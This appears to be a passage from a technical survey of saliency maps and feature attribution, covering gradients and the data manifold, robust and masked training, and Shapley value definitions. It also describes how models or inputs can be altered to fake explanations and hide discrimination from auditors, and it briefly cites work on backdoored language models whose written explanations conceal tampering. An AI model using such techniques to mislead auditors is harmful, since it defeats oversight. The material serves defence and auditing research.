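*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* extends the argument to networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit has its own weight vector, and each update to that vector is again a combination of training inputs, so the vector's normal part stays at its starting value. The input gradient is the sum of the active units' weight vectors, each multiplied by the unit's output weight, so the gradient's normal part is a weighted sum of random starting values.

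Let the inputs have D numbers, the data subspace d dimensions, and let a be the share of hidden units that are active. With standard starting weights, the squared length of the gradient's normal part is almost always between half and twice

a (D − d) / D

For 784-pixel images in a 32-dimensional subspace, with half of the units active, the normal part has a squared length of about 0.48, or a length of about 0.7. The normal part is larger when the data have fewer dimensions.

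Two remedies follow from the proof. Halving the starting weights halves the normal part, and weight decay multiplies the normal part's upper limit by (1 − ηλ)^T, as in the linear model. The paper also tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network, on artificial data and on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. The smaller the first layer's starting weights were, the longer a normal step had to be to change the prediction, while the length needed for a tangent step hardly changed.

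The proof covers only flat data and networks whose output weights stay fixed. The paper leaves open whether it extends to curved manifolds. On a curved manifold, a direction that is normal at one photograph may be tangent at another, in which case training changes the weights along it for reasons unrelated to the first photograph.

Leftover starting weights are probably not the main source of normal gradients in large networks. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) trained ResNets on ImageNet for 90 epochs with a starting learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 and momentum of 0.9. In a linear model, those settings would shrink a weight that the data didn't affect to about 0.02 percent of its starting value. Yet gradient maps of standard ResNets are grainy and differ greatly between networks, as Ye and Farnia's comparisons showed.

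### Off-manifold robustness

Networks trained to resist small disturbances often have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning input gradients that look to people like the relevant object instead of noise. Srinivas and colleagues explain this by off-manifold robustness. Take random noise u that is equally strong in every direction, and let u_N be its normal part. A model f is off-manifold robust to degree ρ at an input x if

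average of (f(x + u_N) − f(x))² ≤ ρ × average of (f(x + u) − f(x))²

For small noise, this is a statement about the gradient g and its normal part g_N:

1. To first order, f(x + u) − f(x) = g · u, and the average of its square is σ²|g|².
2. In the same way, the average for the normal noise is σ²|g_N|², so the ratio of the two averages is |g_N|²/|g|².

A small ρ therefore means that nearly all of the gradient lies along the manifold.

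Srinivas and colleagues then prove that the Bayes optimal classifier has such a gradient. Its values away from the manifold are undefined, so they first add randomness to the data distribution, which gives every class a density everywhere. The theorem is about the classifier extended in this way. With equally common classes, its gradient is

∇ log p(i|x) = ∇ log p(x|i) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇ log p(x|j)

In their construction, every density gradient on the right is tangent to the data manifold, so the classifier's gradient is too.

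The theorem has a further consequence if each image splits into a signal and a distractor. The signal is the smallest set of pixels that leaves the remaining pixels independent of the class. If a dataset shows cats and dogs against the same range of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. The density gradient in the distractor pixels is the same for every class, so it cancels because the class probabilities add up to 1. The gradient of the ideal classifier is therefore zero in the background.

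This split often does not exist in a useful form. In MNIST, the whole digit helps identify the class, so there is no distractor. In a collection that mixes nature photographs with pictures of deep space, the background reveals a lot about the class. The ideal classifier's gradient then covers the background too, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a map that singles out one object.

No real network is the ideal classifier, so Srinivas and colleagues also need to explain why robust training should produce off-manifold robustness. The squared length of the gradient is the sum of the squared lengths of its tangent and normal parts, so a penalty on it pushes both parts to shrink. Shrinking the tangent part makes the classes harder to tell apart, but the normal part can shrink without worsening the fit to the training data. A moderate penalty should therefore remove mostly the normal part,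 and a heavy one should also reduce accuracy. They offer this argument without a rigorous proof.

To test the prediction, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, with input noise and with adversarial training, each at many strengths and with ten random seeds. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. They then measured how much the output changed after random tangent and normal steps of equal length. They also measured how closely the input gradient resembled the score, the gradient of the log density of images, which they took from a diffusion model. All three methods went through the same stages as their strength increased.

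| Regime | Response to normal steps | Response to tangent steps | Accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Larger than to tangent steps at first, then falling | Roughly constant | High | Grainy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Smaller than to tangent steps | Roughly constant | High | Most similar to the score |
| Excessive robustness | Smaller still | Falling | Falls steeply | Less similar again |

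On a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet, similarity to the score also rose and then fell along with accuracy. In another test, each MNIST digit had the letter A above or below it as a distractor. Even a standard network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

A network can pass the definition's comparison of equal steps, responding less to normal steps than to tangent ones, even when most of its gradient is normal to the manifold. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, with 23 normal directions for every tangent one. If a network responded equally to both kinds of step, about 96 percent of its gradient's squared length would be normal, as in a random vector. The normal and tangent parts would be equally long only if the network responded about 4.8 times as strongly to tangent steps as to normal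 ones.

### Measuring gradients on a known manifold

Bordt and colleagues knew the exact manifold of their digit images because they made the images themselves, in four steps:

1. Train a variational autoencoder on MNIST. Its encoder compresses an image into ten numbers, and its decoder turns ten numbers into a 32-by-32-pixel image.
2. Train a helper classifier to reproduce the original labels from the ten numbers and the reconstructed image.
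3. Draw new sets of ten numbers at random, decode them into images and label the images with the helper. Every new image lies on a ten-dimensional surface defined by the decoder.
4. Differentiate the decoder with respect to each of the ten numbers. The resulting ten vectors span the tangent space at that image.

They then trained classifiers on the new images and projected several kinds of attribution onto the tangent space. The table adds gradient times input to the earlier results. For each kind of attribution, it shows the average length of the tangent part as a share of the whole attribution's length, and the normal share that this average implies.

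| Attribution | Tangent share | Normal share |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Gradient, standard training | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The slope in a typical tangent direction was about 3 times the slope in a typical normal direction in the standard network, and about 9 times in the adversarially trained one. But there are about a hundred normal directions for each tangent direction, so more than half of the gradient's squared length was still outside the tangent space.

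Multiplying the gradient by the input, or processing it with SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, raised the tangent share on all six datasets tested, but no method was best on all of them. Part of the gain from multiplication probably doesn't depend on the classifier. In images of digits, most background pixels are always black, so the tangent directions barely involve them, and multiplying by the input sets their scores to zero.

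The experiments on photographs and medical scans used an autoencoder's reconstructions of real images, because attempts to generate convincing images from a small set of numbers had failed. Any fine detail that the autoencoder lost was therefore missing from the classifiers' inputs. The results show how gradients relate to the surface learned by an autoencoder, which may be simpler than the surface of real photographs.

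The gradient's alignment with the tangent space also changes during training. At the start, the gradient was no better aligned than a random vector. Alignment rose in the first training steps, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the later decline. Some alignment appeared even when Bordt and colleagues trained a network on random labels, so a network can pick up the structure of the images without learning anything true about the classes.

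### Logits as a model of the data

Srinivas and colleagues used a generative model's score to judge gradients. In an earlier paper, Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that an ordinary classifier already contains a generative model. The softmax formula still holds if one reads each logit as the log density of images of that class, up to a constant. On this reading, the gradient of the "dog" logit shows how to change an image to make it more typical of dog pictures. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that gradient maps look meaningful when this implicit density resembles the density of real images.

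To test it, they changed the density on purpose. Score matching trains a model so that the gradient of its log density matches that of the data. The data's gradient is unknown, but integration by parts turns the objective into one that needs only the model:

average of (sum of the logit's second derivatives + ½ × squared length of its gradient)

Minimising this makes the logit flat at each training image and lower all around it. Computing the second derivatives takes a lot of computation for a large network, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimated their sum from how much the logit changes when they add a little noise to the image, which takes only one more run of the network. They also trained one network with the opposite aim, called anti-score-matching, and another with a plain penalty on the gradient's length.

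All four networks were ResNet-18s with a smoothed activation function, trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. To judge the implicit density, Srinivas and Fleuret started from random inputs and repeatedly changed them to raise one class's logit. They then tested whether a separately trained classifier could recognise the class of the resulting images.

| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
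|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The quality of the gradient maps followed the last column. The maps were clearest for the networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty and noisiest for the one trained with anti-score-matching, which supports the hypothesis. Accuracy did not follow the same pattern, as the anti-score-matching network classified images better than the score-matched one, whose accuracy was 5.8 points lower than with standard training. Srinivas and Fleuret report that other settings reduce this drop. The plain gradient penalty lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points and produced more recognisable images than score matching, so explicit score matching seems unnecessary.

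Another test compared how well the four networks' gradients explain the standard network, by replacing the pixels with the smallest gradients and measuring how much accuracy the standard network kept. Gradients from the score-matched and penalised networks did better than the standard network's own. Perhaps all the networks rely on similar features, and these two networks' gradients show them more clearly. Or perhaps a clear gradient only shows where the object is, and covering the background does little harm to any good classifier. The test cannot distinguish these possibilities.

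Srinivas and Fleuret advise against explaining classifiers with logit gradients. They argue that if a logit's gradient describes what makes an image typical, it need not describe how the network tells classes apart, and that adding the same function to every logit would change the gradient without changing any probability. Where there is no alternative to logit gradients, they recommend using only networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty.

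### Training on masked inputs

LIME samples points far from the input, so a small gradient perpendicular to the data manifold does not guarantee that the model's outputs on those points are sensible. Including such points in the training data is a more direct solution.

Jain and colleagues blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to a standard ResNet-50. The network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which resemble the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the predictions that changed had little to do with the original ones. They then ran LIME with eight different fill colours and compared the patches it ranked highest. The top patches for any two colours agreed hardly more than those from two random rankings would.

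Retraining the network with half the patches blacked out in every image largely solved the problem. The retrained ResNet-50 kept its predictions much longer as patches disappeared, and LIME's explanations of it outperformed random ones, which they had not done before. Training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors.

Hase and colleagues did the same for text in 2021. They doubled each training batch by adding a masked copy of every example that kept the original label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens. This raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

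Masked training works because it gives the model correct outputs to learn for the altered inputs, which it otherwise lacks (premise 3). In the example model that labels single words as positive or negative, the random seed largely determined the placeholder symbol's score. When the training data includes masked copies, the placeholder appears with real labels. If 60 percent of the words are positive, the best score for the placeholder is 0.6. For a partly masked sentence, the best output is the frequency of each label among sentences that look the same after masking. An explanation then measures how much evidence the hidden words added.

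After masked training, explanations often scored worse on standard measures. One measure is how far the model's confidence falls when someone removes the words that an explanation marks as important. For explanations found by random search, this fall shrank on all five datasets in the main comparison, by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues argue that the earlier scores were too favorable, because the confidence of a model without masked training easily jumps to 0 or 1 on strange inputs. They also concede that the random seed may still have some influence.

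Masked training helps only with the kind of masking it used. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of replacement hardly mattered after masked training, but they trained a separate set of models for each replacement, so a network trained on black patches could still misread grey ones. Masked training also does not constrain the slope of the output under faint pixel noise, so it leaves gradient maps largely unchanged.

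Vision transformers can avoid the need for retraining because they process an image as a set of patches and can run with some left out. Jain and colleagues found that a standard vision transformer mostly kept its predictions when they dropped patches, and that retraining it with missing patches changed little. Dropping patches requires no fill colour, so LIME's results for this model cannot depend on one. But the model was trained only on complete images, so its sensible behaviour on incomplete ones is a fortunate property of the architecture that no training label enforced.

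Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a repair that needs much less computation and leaves the model unchanged. In one of their examples, a vision transformer correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan but classifies the scan as healthy when irrelevant parts are blacked out. They apply a linear correction, Wz + b, to the model's logits z, and choose W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the full input. The fitting problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. They recommend a separate correction for each masking rate.

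This correction was competitive with retraining, and sometimes better, across medical images, text and tables, with models including the language model Llama-3.1-8B. On the brain scans, LIME's explanations of the corrected model also identified features that better preserved the prediction on their own. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often a superficial property of the model's outputs.

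That conclusion may be too broad, because they measure bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on full inputs. A model that ignored the masked scan and guessed "tumour" at the usual rate would show no bias. The correction also uses only the logits, so it cannot recover evidence that does not reach them. If LIME explained logits instead of probabilities, a single correction would only mix the existing class explanations, with weights given by W, and b would affect only the intercept. Such a correction can undo a general shift towards "healthy", but it cannot repair scores that were arbitrary for every class.

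### From a clean map to a faithful one

Robust training produces cleaner maps, but in the bank example a clean map is faithful only to the model that produced it. Long training with weight decay brings the weights close to (0.086, 0.034), and these correctly describe how the retrained model scores any record, realistic or not. They do not describe the old model, whose weights are (−0.059, 0.397), even though the two models agree on every real customer. The bank can therefore use the new explanation only if it replaces the old model with the new one.

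Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, try to bridge this gap by making a robust copy of a model that stays close to the original. Their method alternates between finding the smallest part of each image that preserves the copy's output and tuning the copy so that erasing the rest changes that output little. The tuning also keeps the copy's outputs on full images near the original's. On three datasets, the copy's predictions matched the original's for at least 99.5 percent of full images.

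The bank's models show that agreement on real images cannot establish that the copy uses the same features. One of the three experiments provides better evidence. Bhalla and colleagues added a small, barely visible patch of noise to the chest X-rays of healthy patients. When they moved the patch to the pneumonia images, the original network's accuracy fell from 100 percent to zero, so it must have relied on the patch. The copy's explanations overlapped with the patch by 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the other methods, which they applied to the original network, the best scored 0.53 and the plain gradient scored 0.02.

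Only one feature mattered in that dataset. The proof that the method finds the right features requires a signal without redundancy. The bank's data don't meet this requirement, because income alone or tax alone determines the score. A copy tuned to need as few features as possible could drop one of them even if the original used both.

Human judgments of whether a map looks right are even weaker evidence. In a user study by Bordt and colleagues, participants compared the tangent and normal parts of attributions for digits. They chose the tangent part as more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons and the normal part in none. But a random vector in the tangent space also looks structured, though it contains no information about any classifier. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat alignment with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. In 2022 they hypothesized that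 aligned attributions are "more structured and explanatory", but in the version published in 2023 they claim only that such attributions are more perceptually aligned.

A reader who wants to know about unrealistic inputs, like the engineer with the dirty lens, does not need alignment. A natural-looking map could also be misleading. A doctor would expect a good map for the X-ray network to highlight the lungs, but such a map would have hidden the network's reliance on the patch.

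## How explanations can be changed after training

Anyone who controls a trained model can change its explanations while keeping its predictions on real data almost the same. Explanations can also be changed without touching the model, by altering the input too slightly for anyone to notice. In the case against saliency maps, the first finding supports premise 3, that training hardly constrains a model's behaviour off the data manifold, while the second supports the separate objection that the gradient may be quite different a short distance from the input.

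Altering the model and altering the input also endanger different people. A bank could alter its own model to mislead an auditor. Anyone who handles a scan before the model receives it could alter the scan to mislead a doctor, even if the model is unaltered.

### Altered models

The extension theorem guarantees that some function agrees with a classifier on all real data but has an almost arbitrary gradient. It does not establish that any real network computes such a function. Anders and colleagues tested whether one could in 2020, using three collections of small images: MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They continued training ordinary convolutional networks to keep the outputs close to the original network's while making the explanations look like a picture of the number 42.

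The structural similarity between the new explanations and the picture was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The mean squared error between the old and new outputs was on the order of 0.001, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. The table gives the figures for each dataset as ranges across four kinds of explanation: gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation.

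| Dataset | Original accuracy | Accuracy after the change | Error in the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97% | 98.84–98.96% | 0.0011–0.0013 |
| FashionMNIST | 94.72% | 94.48–94.68% | 0.00004–0.00015 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.47% | 91.53–92.08% | 0.0065–0.0093 |

Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-10 than the overall figures suggest, by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. That is still fewer than 100 of the 10,000 test images, and an auditor who saw only the altered network's accuracy would have no reason to be suspicious.

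The experiment addresses the sceptic's objection because the altered networks have the same architecture as the originals and were trained by ordinary gradient descent. The 42 also appeared in the maps for test images, so the networks had not merely memorised a map for each training image. In the published examples, one altered network produced the 42 under all three gradient-based methods, so agreement between several explanation methods is weak evidence that any of them is right.

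However, the outputs did change a little, and even a tiny change in outputs can accompany a large change in slope along the manifold, as Srinivas and Fleuret showed with a sine wave. The accuracy figures alone therefore don't prove that the manipulation used directions normal to the data. Anders and colleagues provided better evidence by removing the estimated normal part from each explanation, after which the maps of the original and altered networks looked alike again.

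These networks were trained to have misleading gradients, so the experiment also doesn't show that ordinary training produces them by accident. The large normal gradients that Bordt and colleagues measured in ordinary networks are more relevant to that question.

### Altered inputs

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs rather than the network. In one example, a photograph of a dog still looks the same and gets the same classification, but its explanation now matches that of a cat photograph. They tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, using 100 ImageNet photographs for each. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was on the order of 0.001. Three other convolutional networks gave comparable results, but all four designs date from 2017 or earlier.

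We can picture the network's output as the height of a landscape. The gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour line through the input. Moving the input along the contour leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient turns wherever the contour bends. On a circular contour of radius r, moving a distance s turns the gradient by s/r radians. If r is 0.01, moving about 0.03 takes the input halfway round the circle, where the gradient points the opposite way.

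Dombrowski and colleagues proved a version of this for many dimensions. They scale each gradient to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and show that between two inputs on the same contour

change in the scaled gradient ≤ largest curvature × distance along the contour

Curvature measures how sharply the contour bends, and equals 1/r for a circle of radius r. The distance is measured along the contour, so it can be much longer than the straight line between the two inputs. Two almost identical photographs may therefore be far apart along the contour. The theorem sets only an upper limit on the change in the explanation, but the experiments show that large changes do occur.

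The contours of a ReLU network have sharp corners, with infinite curvature, where linear regions meet. Replacing ReLU with softplus rounds off these corners, and the network's curvature is then provably at most a constant times β, the softplus sharpness setting. A smaller β therefore guarantees a steadier gradient direction, as long as the gradient does not come close to zero.

This suggests a defence called β-smoothing, which keeps the ReLU network for predictions but computes the explanation with softplus instead of ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues found that lowering β to around 1 restored the original explanation of an altered photograph for all six methods. SmoothGrad had the same effect. For a network with one layer, the two are equivalent if SmoothGrad uses a particular bell-shaped noise distribution, because the slope of softplus at x is the probability that x plus such noise is positive.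 SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50 runs of the network, while β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass. Both kinds of smoothed map were also much harder to manipulate when the attack targeted them directly.

As with SmoothGrad, the drawback is that the explanation describes a different function from the original network. At an input of 0, a softplus unit with β = 1 outputs 0.69, while a ReLU unit outputs 0, and such differences can build up through many layers.

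The altered photograph is so close to the original that it is barely farther from the data manifold than a photograph with faint sensor noise. Limiting an explanation method to realistic images would therefore not remove this weakness, since the contours can also bend sharply along the manifold.

### Keeping only the tangent part

Anders and colleagues propose tangent-space projection as a defense against altered models. It keeps only the part of the gradient tangent to the data manifold, which is the same for any two models that agree exactly on the manifold. In the bank example, projection raises gender's share of the total weight from about 0.06 percent back to 88 percent.

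The difficulty is finding the tangent space at a given image. Anders and colleagues estimate it in two ways:

- The hyperplane method finds the image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fits a flat surface through them. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, they used a surface of 30 dimensions, which was enough to reconstruct the images well.
- The autoencoder method differentiates an autoencoder's decoder, as Bordt and colleagues later did, and takes the directions in which the decoded image changes most as the tangent space.

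The hyperplane method works only if an image's neighbours are slight variations of the image itself. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are too varied and too few for this, so Anders and colleagues needed the autoencoder method there. They used a separate autoencoder for each class, and the computation took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They expected ImageNet to be harder still. Their proof that the autoencoder gives the right directions assumes perfect reconstruction, which no real autoencoder achieves.

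They then trained networks to manipulate the projected explanations directly. On FashionMNIST, the projected explanations stayed much farther from the target picture than unprojected ones did, even when training gave matching the target more than twice as much weight. The theory predicts this, since changing the tangent part also changes the outputs on real data. The projected maps also looked less noisy.

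Projection is sensitive to errors in the estimated tangent space when the gradient's normal part is very large. In the bank's manipulated gradient, the normal part has a length of about 1,077. If the estimated direction of the data were off by half a degree, projection would leave behind some of that normal part, about ten times as large as the weight on gender.

The guarantee is also weaker for integrated gradients, because most points on its path are off the manifold, where models that agree on real data can still differ even in the tangent part of their gradients. Anders and colleagues project every gradient onto the tangent space at the original image, and their only justification is that they found this makes explanations more robust in practice.

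### Catching inconsistent answers

Researchers have also built models whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide the features the models use. SHAP estimates Shapley values and, like LIME, queries the model on altered inputs. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) presents a way to detect such models using only their final decisions.

The method checks whether a model answers unusual queries consistently with its answers on similar real records.

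1. The auditor collects real records that the model's owner is unlikely to have used in training, and asks the model for a decision on each.
2. For any new query, the auditor finds the nearest of these records. Let a be the typical distance to neighbours with the same decision as the query, and b the distance to those with a different decision. The query's consistency score is b/(a + b).
3. The auditor compares the scores of LIME's or SHAP's altered inputs with those of real records. If the altered inputs score much lower, the auditor suspects deception.

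The score is 0.75 if neighbours with the same decision are 1 unit away and the others are 3 units away, and 0.25 if those distances are reversed.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested the method on three datasets: COMPAS (criminal defendants' risk of reoffending), German Credit, and Communities and Crime (crime rates in American communities). The table shows roughly how much lower the average score was for altered inputs than for real records. Where a cell has two figures, each is for a different deceptive model.

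| Dataset | LIME, open model | LIME, deceptive models | SHAP, open model | SHAP, deceptive models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

With a suitable threshold, the method flagged every deceptive model and no open ones. For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 works. For LIME, the threshold has to be between 0.11 and 0.12, because LIME's samples are so unlike real records that even an open model's outputs on them look inconsistent. An auditor with a new dataset would not know where such a narrow range lies.

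The models in this test also followed simple rules. If premise 3 is right, a complex network could answer unusual queries erratically even if nobody designed it to, and the detector would have trouble distinguishing that from fraud.

Carmichael and Scheirer also repair the explanations by discarding the queries with suspicious answers and drawing new ones. On COMPAS, they scored how well LIME's ranking matched the features the model used. The score was 0.31 for the open model and 0.23 and 0.10 for the two deceptive ones. The repair raised the deceptive models' scores to 0.30 and 0.31, and their explanations again showed that race mattered. But on Communities and Crime, the repair lowered the open model's score from 0.21 to 0.16.

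Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler defence in *SHLIME*, which is to multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They first replicated the earlier COMPAS experiments with nearly identical results. They used the F1 score, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well the deceptive models recognised an explainer's queries. As that score rose, LIME failed abruptly at about 0.75, while SHAP began to fail at about 0.5 but got worse only gradually. For the combined score, what they call explanation accuracy stayed above 0.8 until an F1 score of about 0.75, then declined gradually.

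Chauhan and colleagues used only COMPAS, and they acknowledge that they did not build a deceptive model aimed at SHLIME. They also did not test whether multiplication makes explanations of honest models worse. It might, because if LIME and SHAP both give a feature a negative score, the product is positive, so evidence against a decision becomes evidence for it. And if a deceptive model brings either score to zero, the product is also zero, even when the other method clearly exposes the feature.

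*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) addresses the same problem by scoring the explanations instead of the model's answers. It tests AXE, a measure of explanation quality that does not require knowing the model's true reasons. In a replication of an earlier attack, AXE always scored explanations that named the decisive feature higher than those that named a decoy.

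### What a supplied explanation can prove

An auditor often cannot run these checks and has to work with explanations that the model's owner supplies. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied an auditor who receives a random set of real inputs, with the model's decision and an explanation for each. They treat an explanation as a simple classifier that should match the model within some region around the input. To check it, the auditor needs other real inputs from that region.

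In high dimensions, each region contains hardly any records. If a table has 30 unrelated columns and a region covers the middle half of the records in each column, the region contains about one record in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor needs more records as the regions shrink, and conclude that customers who pool their decisions and explanations cannot check the explanations in typical modern applications. The result does not cover Shapley values, which have no such region.

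Even with unlimited real records, this audit could not establish that an explanation is trustworthy. The bank's three scores agree on every real customer, so all three would pass as explanations of the same model, even though they contradict one another about tax. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore call passing their test necessary but not sufficient for trust.

A model's owner can also mislead people by choosing which true explanations to show them. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) study this in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, a bank might truthfully tell a rejected applicant that a higher income and two more years of work would have secured the loan, without mentioning that being a man would also have been enough.

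Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider who claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that involved sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who could rerun the stated procedure found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but found evidence of the deception in eight of the first 100. The researchers also compared searches with and without this restriction in 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over 500 people. The restricted search gave the simpler explanations in 25 pairs, so ordinary random variation can hide deliberate selection. They recommend fixing and standardising the procedure in advance instead of trying to detect selection afterwards. That advice also applies to LIME, whose explanations can change with the fill colour, the width of the weighting and the random seed.

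Popoola and Sheppard (2026) generalize from such results in their survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They argue that any explanation method that relies only on a model's inputs and outputs can give identical explanations for a fair model and an unfair one, so it cannot certify that a model reasons fairly. Because their argument assumes that the model can behave one way on the auditor's queries and another way in use, it rules out a guarantee of fairness but not the detection of unfairness in particular cases. They also credit Anders and colleagues with an impossibility result for post-hoc explanation methods in general, which is broader than what Anders and colleagues proved.

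Written explanations have the same limit. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) examines language models that classify a text and explain the label in words. Checking whether the explanation fit the text gave a strong warning sign of hidden tampering, but determining whether the stated reason caused the decision remained an open problem.

An explanation is more useful as evidence against whoever supplied it than as evidence in their favor. If a bank's explanation shows that gender counted, the auditor has a reason to investigate, since the bank had an incentive to hide this. An explanation that leaves gender out is much weaker evidence, because both a fair model and a manipulated one could produce it. Reproducing the explanation from shared code and a fixed seed shows the auditor how the bank computed it, but not what else the bank tried.

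More access to a model helps auditors detect some of this manipulation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested whether an auditor can tell a model's real answer from one that the developer took from a different input. Across 1,500 small classifiers, access to the model's internals mattered most for this task, and the early hidden layers helped more than later ones. More queries and more computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a model treats two groups. The results may not carry over to large models, and the auditor's detector learned from labelled examples of manipulation, which a real auditor may not have.

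Access to the weights does not by itself reveal the manipulation, because the misleading saliency map is the true gradient of the altered model. The model's decisions on real customers are harder to disguise, since the owner wants to keep them. In the bank example, men and women with equal incomes get scores 1.8 apart both before and after the manipulation, so an auditor can find the discrimination without a saliency map. This test works only if the bank uses the same model for the auditor as for its customers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that changing a small number of answers can be enough to hide unfairness, and proposes a protocol that stops the provider from tailoring its answers to the audit. The test also needs realistic records that differ in only one feature. Such records exist for gender and income, but not for tax, because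 customers with the same income pay the same tax.

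## Whether explanations should use only realistic inputs

A model can be built to hide from LIME which features it uses, because LIME's standard sampling queries the model on inputs that never occur in real data. Building explanations from realistic inputs only makes this deception much harder, but it also discards information about how the model works. When two features always go together in real data, realistic inputs can't show which of them the model uses.

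Researchers have argued about this trade-off mainly for Shapley values, where the two positions differ in a single choice.

### Two ways to remove a feature

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its players. In an explanation, the players are the features, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output. Let v(S) be the output to expect when only the features in the set S are known. Start with no known features, add them one at a time in some order, and credit each feature with the change in v when it joins. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

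φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, one of which is that a player who never changes v gets zero. But the proof takes v as given, so someone still has to decide how to fill in the features outside S, and there are two main ways to do it.

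- Interventional values draw the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones. For a bank customer with an income of 50, the calculation might keep the income and take the tax from a customer who earns 20.
- Conditional values draw the missing features from cases that match the known ones. If tax is always 0.4 times income, an income of 50 always comes with a tax of 20.

The first method splices two records together, often producing one unlike any real record. If its draws are accurate, the second method produces only realistic records. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions of v agree only when the features are independent.

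The paper that introduced SHAP defined v conditionally, but its software drew the missing features independently because that is much easier to compute. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argued that this shortcut is an error that can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model, and extended the software to handle dependent features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that drawing the features independently is correct and that the conditional definition is wrong.

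### Two features that are always equal

Janzing and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose two databases record whether a person owns a home, and they always agree. Half of the people are owners, coded as 1, and the rest are coded as 0. The model outputs the first entry and ignores the second. For an owner, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, which leaves a difference of ½ to divide between the two entries.

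| Known entries | v, interventional | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only in the third row. When only the second entry is known, the interventional method draws the first at random, so half of the time the model outputs 1. Half of the resulting inputs describe impossible people, who own a home in one database but not in the other. Under the conditional method, the first entry must also be 1.

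Two features can be added in two orders, each with weight ½. The second entry's interventional value is ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0, so the first entry gets the full ½. The second entry's conditional value is ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼, and the first entry gets the same. The conditional method therefore splits the credit equally between the first entry, which the model uses, and the second, which it does not.

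A model that reads only the second entry would give the same output as the original model for every real person, and so would a model that outputs 10 times the second entry minus 9 times the first.

| Model | Interventional values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | ½, 0 | ¼, ¼ |
| Second entry | 0, ½ | ¼, ¼ |
| 10 × second − 9 × first | −4½, 5 | ¼, ¼ |

The interventional values depend on the model's formula, even where differences in the formula don't change the output for any real person. The conditional values depend only on the model's outputs for real people, so they are the same for all three models.

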